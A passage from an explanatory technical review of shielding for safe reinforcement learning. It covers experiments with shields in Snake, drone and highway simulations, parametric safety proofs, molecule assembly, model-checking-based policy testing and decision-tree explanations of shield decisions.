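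Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake towards apples and must avoid hitting the other snake. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, each of the 200 computations they timed took less than a second. At 20 steps, the slowest took about 3 seconds, and near 30 the average exceeded 10 seconds, because the time grows exponentially with the horizon. A simple learning agent with a shield won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent without one.

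For a deep RL agent, they also tested whether training with a shield produces a policy that is safe without it. Some shields only blocked actions, while others also gave the agent a penalty of 100 points for each blocked action, so that it could learn which ones were unsafe. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one (ε = 0.01). The agents in this test had a reward that encouraged them to cut off the other snake:

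| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, ε = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, ε = 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, ε = 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded agent during training but did worse once the shield was removed. Penalties closed less than half of this gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties arrive too early, for actions that might lead to a collision several steps later, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what is actually dangerous. Like Alshiekh and colleagues, they conclude that the shield is still needed after training.

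Online shielding removes the need to analyse every state in advance, but it sets no upper limit on computation time, so the agent must be able to wait if a result is late. It also suits only tasks with enough time between decisions. The 2022 paper describes the method as applicable to unknown and changing environments, because the program builds its small models from the current situation. However, somebody still has to supply the probabilities with which the other agents choose their routes, and the method does not correct them if they are wrong.

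### Guarantees that survive learning

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) criticise both fixed and adaptive shields in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. A fixed model has to allow for everything its designer does not know, which can make the shield far too cautious. They argue that existing adaptive shields either handle only simple kinds of uncertainty or lack rigorous guarantees that cover the whole process from measurement to action. They give methods based on Gaussian processes, a statistical technique for estimating unknown functions, as an example of the second fault. The same criticism applies to the traffic shields, which treat estimated probabilities as correct.

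Their alternative is to prove safety once, in advance, for every value that the unknown quantities might have within certain bounds. Measurements then tighten the bounds while the system runs. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. If the driver commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. Let B be the strongest braking command, θ_low a lower bound on θ, and φ_high an upper bound on φ. The train is then certain to brake at a rate of at least θ_low·B − φ_high, and from speed v it needs a distance of at most

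v² / (2(θ_low·B − φ_high))

Suppose the train travels at 40 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. With initial bounds of θ_low = 0.6 and φ_high = 0.1, the shield must reserve 1,600 metres for braking. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, about 941 metres is enough, so the shield can let the train accelerate for longer. The proof covers both cases, so nobody has to repeat it when the bounds change.

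The measurements contain random errors, so a bound can still be wrong. The method limits the probability of such a mistake, which makes the final guarantee probabilistic. It also requires an expert to write the model, choose the form of the unknown quantities and prove that the controller is safe, whereas TEMPEST computes a shield automatically from a model and a property.

The two approaches also treat old data differently. The traffic shields give old observations less and less weight, so their estimates can follow a sudden change such as a blocked highway. Feng and colleagues replace a bound only when a new one is tighter. This is valid in the train example because θ and φ are constant. If the brakes wore out during the journey, the shield would keep using the old bound and leave too little distance for braking, unless the expert had included wear in the model.

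## Experiments on training, testing and explaining learned agents

### Training with and without a shield

In the simulation with a hostile second drone, described earlier, the shield prevented every collision without reducing the reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also reports a test in which the danger is wind and the designer has to decide how much risk to accept.

The drone again delivers a package on a grid with buildings. Each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone that way. Könighofer and colleagues trained one agent without a shield and three with pre-shields that looked 20 steps ahead, with ε set to 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The lower ε was, the fewer violations occurred. The agents also learned different routes:

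- **No shield:** the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building.
- **ε = 0.03 or 0.05:** a route between the buildings that keeps slightly farther away from them.
- **ε = 0:** a long detour around the buildings, which lowered the final reward.

The two shielded agents that could take some risk learned faster and earned more than both of the others. A pre-shield only removes options, so the unshielded agent could have flown the same route as those two. Its lower reward means it had not found the best policy by the end of training. Könighofer and colleagues attribute the advantage to the smaller search space, since the shield rules out the riskiest routes and leaves most of the others open.

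Pranger and Könighofer ran two similar comparisons in 2026 with TEMPESTPY, averaging five runs for each setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, where it had a 0.1 probability of slipping in the direction of the tile's tilt. The shields used an unlimited horizon and thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Both shielded agents earned a high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent fell in throughout training but still reached a reasonable reward, so it could have been mistaken for a safe agent if judged by reward alone.

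In the second comparison, an adversary patrolled the grid on a fixed route and the shield allowed no risk (ε = 0). The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, and its reward stayed low. Because the shield was based on a model in which the adversary always makes the most harmful move, the shield was more cautious than necessary, but the shielded agent still completed its task.

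The software generates the models for both comparisons from the environments themselves, so model and environment are, in Pranger and Könighofer's words, "aligned by construction". This makes the comparisons a clean test of the software, but they cannot show what happens when a model is wrong. Rieder and colleagues encountered such a case when they trained an agent to drive on a simulated three-lane highway with a shield that allowed no risk over an unlimited horizon. The agent crashed a small number of times even though collisions were impossible according to the model. They attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in the model.

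A shield can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that exploring unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy. One remedy they mention is to relax the threshold as the agent improves. None of the drone and grid tests shows a shielded agent learning more slowly than an unshielded one, but the tasks were small and avoiding danger was the hard part. On a grid of slippery ice with holes, for example, Rieder and colleagues found that the unshielded agent never left the safe area near its start, while the shielded one learned to reach the goal.

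The comparisons also favour the shield because the shielded agent benefits from a model of the dangers, while the unshielded agent has only a penalty for each violation. None of these experiments includes another approach to safe RL that the survey describes, which gives the agent a separate cost function for safety.

### Assembling molecules

Formal methods can also prepare a task for learned agents instead of correcting their actions. A scanning tunnelling microscope can move single molecules across a surface with its tip, but experts need months to assemble about 100 atoms by hand. In *Efficient and Safe Molecular Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Solving* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Pranger, Ramsauer and colleagues divided the job between a planner and RL agents.

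The planner first assigns each molecule to a target so that the total distance is as short as possible. Each molecule then needs an empty corridor to its target. Any other molecule sitting in that corridor has to move first. If the corridor crosses another molecule's target, the molecule using the corridor has to move before the other one. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions, looks for a sequence that follows all these rules. If there is none, the planner forbids the conflicting assignments and starts again. Once there is a valid sequence, RL agents steer the molecules along their corridors one at a time.

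In 165 simulated runs with structures of up to 420 molecules, the agents moved more than 30,000 molecules and caused 10 collisions. The plan prevents collisions only if each molecule stays in its corridor. The agents earn reward for keeping it there, but this doesn't guarantee that they will. Adherence to the corridor ranged from 97.3% to 99.8%, depending on the type of molecule. Pranger and colleagues have yet to overcome the differences between the simulator and a real microscope, whose tip can change during use.

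### Testing where decisions matter

A trained agent's policy needs checking if the agent may have to work without a shield, or if its designer wants to know how often a shield would have to correct its actions. Ordinary testing leaves some states unchecked. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) combines testing with model checking so that a limited number of queries to the policy can classify every state in a model as safe or unsafe.

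The user supplies an MDP, a safety property and the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe. The program then repeats five steps:

1. For every state, it computes two probabilities of staying safe. The best case assumes that the policy takes the safest action wherever its choice is still unknown. The worst case assumes that it takes the most dangerous one.
2. It marks a state as safe if the worst case meets the requirement, and as failing if even the best case falls short.
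3. It ranks the states by how much the choice of action matters.
4. It queries the policy in the highest-ranked states and records the chosen actions.
5. It deletes all other actions in those states from the model.

The program stops when the two probabilities nearly agree in every state, or when it has used up its budget of queries. The importance of a state s is the difference between its best and worst actions:

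importance(s) = max best(s, a) − min best(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are taken over the actions a, and best(s, a) is the probability of staying safe if the policy takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible.

The drone grid from earlier illustrates the ranking. Suppose again that the wind diverts the drone with probability 0.04, and that cells 3B and 4B carry no risk. In 4A, flying north keeps the drone safe with probability 0.96, while flying east always ends in a building, so the importance of 4A is 0.96. In 3A, flying north is safe. Flying east leads to 4A with probability 0.96 and to 4B otherwise, so the drone's best chance of staying safe is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 1 ≈ 0.96. The importance of 3A is therefore about 0.04, so the program queries the policy in 4A first.

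If the policy flies east in 4A, the best case there drops to 0. Flying east from 3A then has a best case of 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.04, and the importance of 3A rises to 0.96, so the program queries 3A next. In this way, the search spreads backwards from each hazard until it has found every state from which the policy behaves unsafely.

Calculating the worst case makes it possible to prove that a policy is safe without querying it in every state. The calculation uses the most dangerous choice wherever the program has not queried the policy, so if the model is correct, the policy's true probability of staying safe is at least as high as the calculated one. For instance, any path to a hazard passes through the states around it. Once the program knows that the policy acts safely in all of those, states farther away are safe whatever the policy does in them.

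### What the tests found

The first experiment used a 7 × 7 grid with lava surrounded by slippery tiles. The agent could face in four directions, which made 196 states, and it was required never to enter the lava. Pranger and colleagues trained one policy from a single starting position and another from random ones. For the first policy, 33 queries were enough to classify every state, 145 as safe and 51 as failing. When they queried states in random order instead, the program had to query almost all of them. Testing the second policy took a single round, and the policy was safe in every state where safety was possible.

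The 51 failing states include some from which no policy could meet the requirement and others that the agent may never reach from its usual starting position, so their number does not measure how often the first policy would enter the lava. The method covers every state in the model equally, which is useful if the agent might start somewhere unexpected.

For the second experiment, they took drone policies that other researchers had designed to be safe, each for a different strength of random wind. The model had 25,517 states, and the drone had to avoid buildings and stay within the boundaries with a probability of at least 0.95. At the three lowest of the five wind strengths, the policies were safe wherever safety was possible. At the two highest, the program found 15 and 775 states, respectively, in which the policy fell short although a safer policy existed. Querying important states first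 reduced the time from about 30 minutes to less than 5 at the lowest wind strength, but only from 67 minutes to 40 at the highest.

Random testing of the same policies was less useful. With a budget of 50,000 queries, it produced an average of 613 failed tests at the second-highest noise level, where only 15 states had an avoidable problem. A failed test records one bad outcome but does not show whether the risk was above 5% or whether any policy could have avoided it.

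The method can also test how well an agent performs, by comparing expected rewards instead of probabilities of staying safe. In a 426-state model of part of Barcelona, the agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down one-way streets. The method identified several crossings where one policy took a wrong turn, and proved that another policy was optimal everywhere in the model.

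The largest experiment tested a policy for the Atari game *Skiing*, in which the player must avoid trees and poles. The model had about 2.2 million states, and testing the policy from every important one would have taken a lot of computation. Pranger and colleagues therefore grouped similar important states into clusters and ran the policy from 20% of the states in each. They marked a whole cluster as failing if any of these runs ended in a collision, and as safe otherwise.

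With clusters of 25 states on average, this version needed up to five times fewer tests. Larger clusters saved fewer tests, because the program marked more states as unsafe after a single collision and then had to test more around them. The skier avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle.

With clustering, however, the results are no longer proven, because a cluster can pass even if one of its untested states is unsafe. The program then treats the cluster as settled and carries the mistake into later rounds. It can also mark safe states as failing, which is less harmful but can make a policy look worse than it is.

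Even without clustering, the method needs a correct model small enough to analyse in full and a deterministic policy, one that always chooses the same action in the same state. Many RL algorithms produce policies that choose randomly among actions with learned probabilities. A tester can make such a policy deterministic by always taking its most likely action, but the result then applies only to the modified policy. Pranger and colleagues plan to extend the method to policies with random choices and to learn the model during training.

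Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, cite the method as a way of making verification tractable, but neither build on it nor dispute it. They object that most policy-testing methods tailor tests to a single policy, although developers usually train several. Their alternative selects situations that many policies fail and at least one passes, since a test that no policy can pass doesn't show how good a policy is. In four simplified Atari games, between about 40% and 90% of the candidate tests were passed by at least one policy, depending on the game and how the tests were generated. The rest might have been impossible or just very hard. With a model, testers can tell which, because the first best-case calculation identifies every state from which no policy can meet the requirement. That calculation does not depend on the policy, so testers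 could reuse it for each new one.

### Explaining a shield's decisions

Pranger and colleagues suggest that their ranking could also help people understand an agent by showing which of its decisions matter most. Rieder and colleagues instead explain the shield, whose lookup table contains no reasons for its entries. Their program turns the table into decision trees. Each node tests a condition on the state, such as whether an obstacle is less than 5 metres away, and the result determines the next node.

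A single tree for the whole shield can grow too large to read, so they divide the explanation into three levels:

1. **The state.** One tree, computed in advance, sorts states into four categories. In a safe state, every action has a risk of at most ε. In a critical state, only some do. In a dangerous state, none does, though nothing has gone wrong yet. In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened.
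2. **The actions.** A second tree covers only the group of states to which the current one belongs. It explains which actions the shield allows or, in a dangerous state, which action is the least risky.
3. **The consequences.** For a forbidden action, the program collects the most likely sequences of events that end in a violation, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible after that action. It stops when their combined probability is high enough to show that the action breaks the limit.

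In their introductory example, a car at position 3 approaches an object at position 7. The first level classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second explains that the car must brake because the distance is below 5 metres. The third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would reach position 5, where braking could no longer prevent a collision.

The next table compares the number of entries in each shield with the number of nodes in the trees. The second-level figures are averages, because each group of states has its own tree.

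| Environment | Shield | Single tree | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

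Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. For the largest shield, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and splitting it into levels reduces the part a person has to read by another factor of about five. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for this case, just under 70 nodes for the first level and 36 for the second, but this does not change the comparison. Splitting does not help in the simplest environment, because the single tree has only seven nodes. Individual trees can also be larger than the averages suggest, and one second-level tree for two lanes with variable speed has 81 nodes.

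The trees are compact largely because the researchers wrote some of the questions in them by hand, such as how much distance would remain if the car accelerated. Rieder and colleagues report that one more question of this kind would shrink the largest tree drastically, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of the problem. They plan to automate this step. On the ice grids, the trees also grew when holes covered 20% of the area, because neighbouring holes interact and make critical states harder to distinguish from dangerous ones.

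Tree size is only a rough measure of how understandable an explanation is, and Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested the trees with users. Computation time may also matter. In the three-lane case with variable speed, computing a second-level tree took up to 3.6 seconds on average, during which a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 90 metres. This is too slow for explaining decisions to a driver on the road, but fast enough for an engineer reviewing an incident.

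The trees explain why the shield forbids an action, but not why the agent prefers one allowed action to another. They reproduce the shield's classification exactly, including any errors it inherits from the model. The three-lane highway with variable speed is also where the shielded agent crashed during training. After one of those crashes, an engineer could have used the trees to see why the shield considered the agent's action safe.
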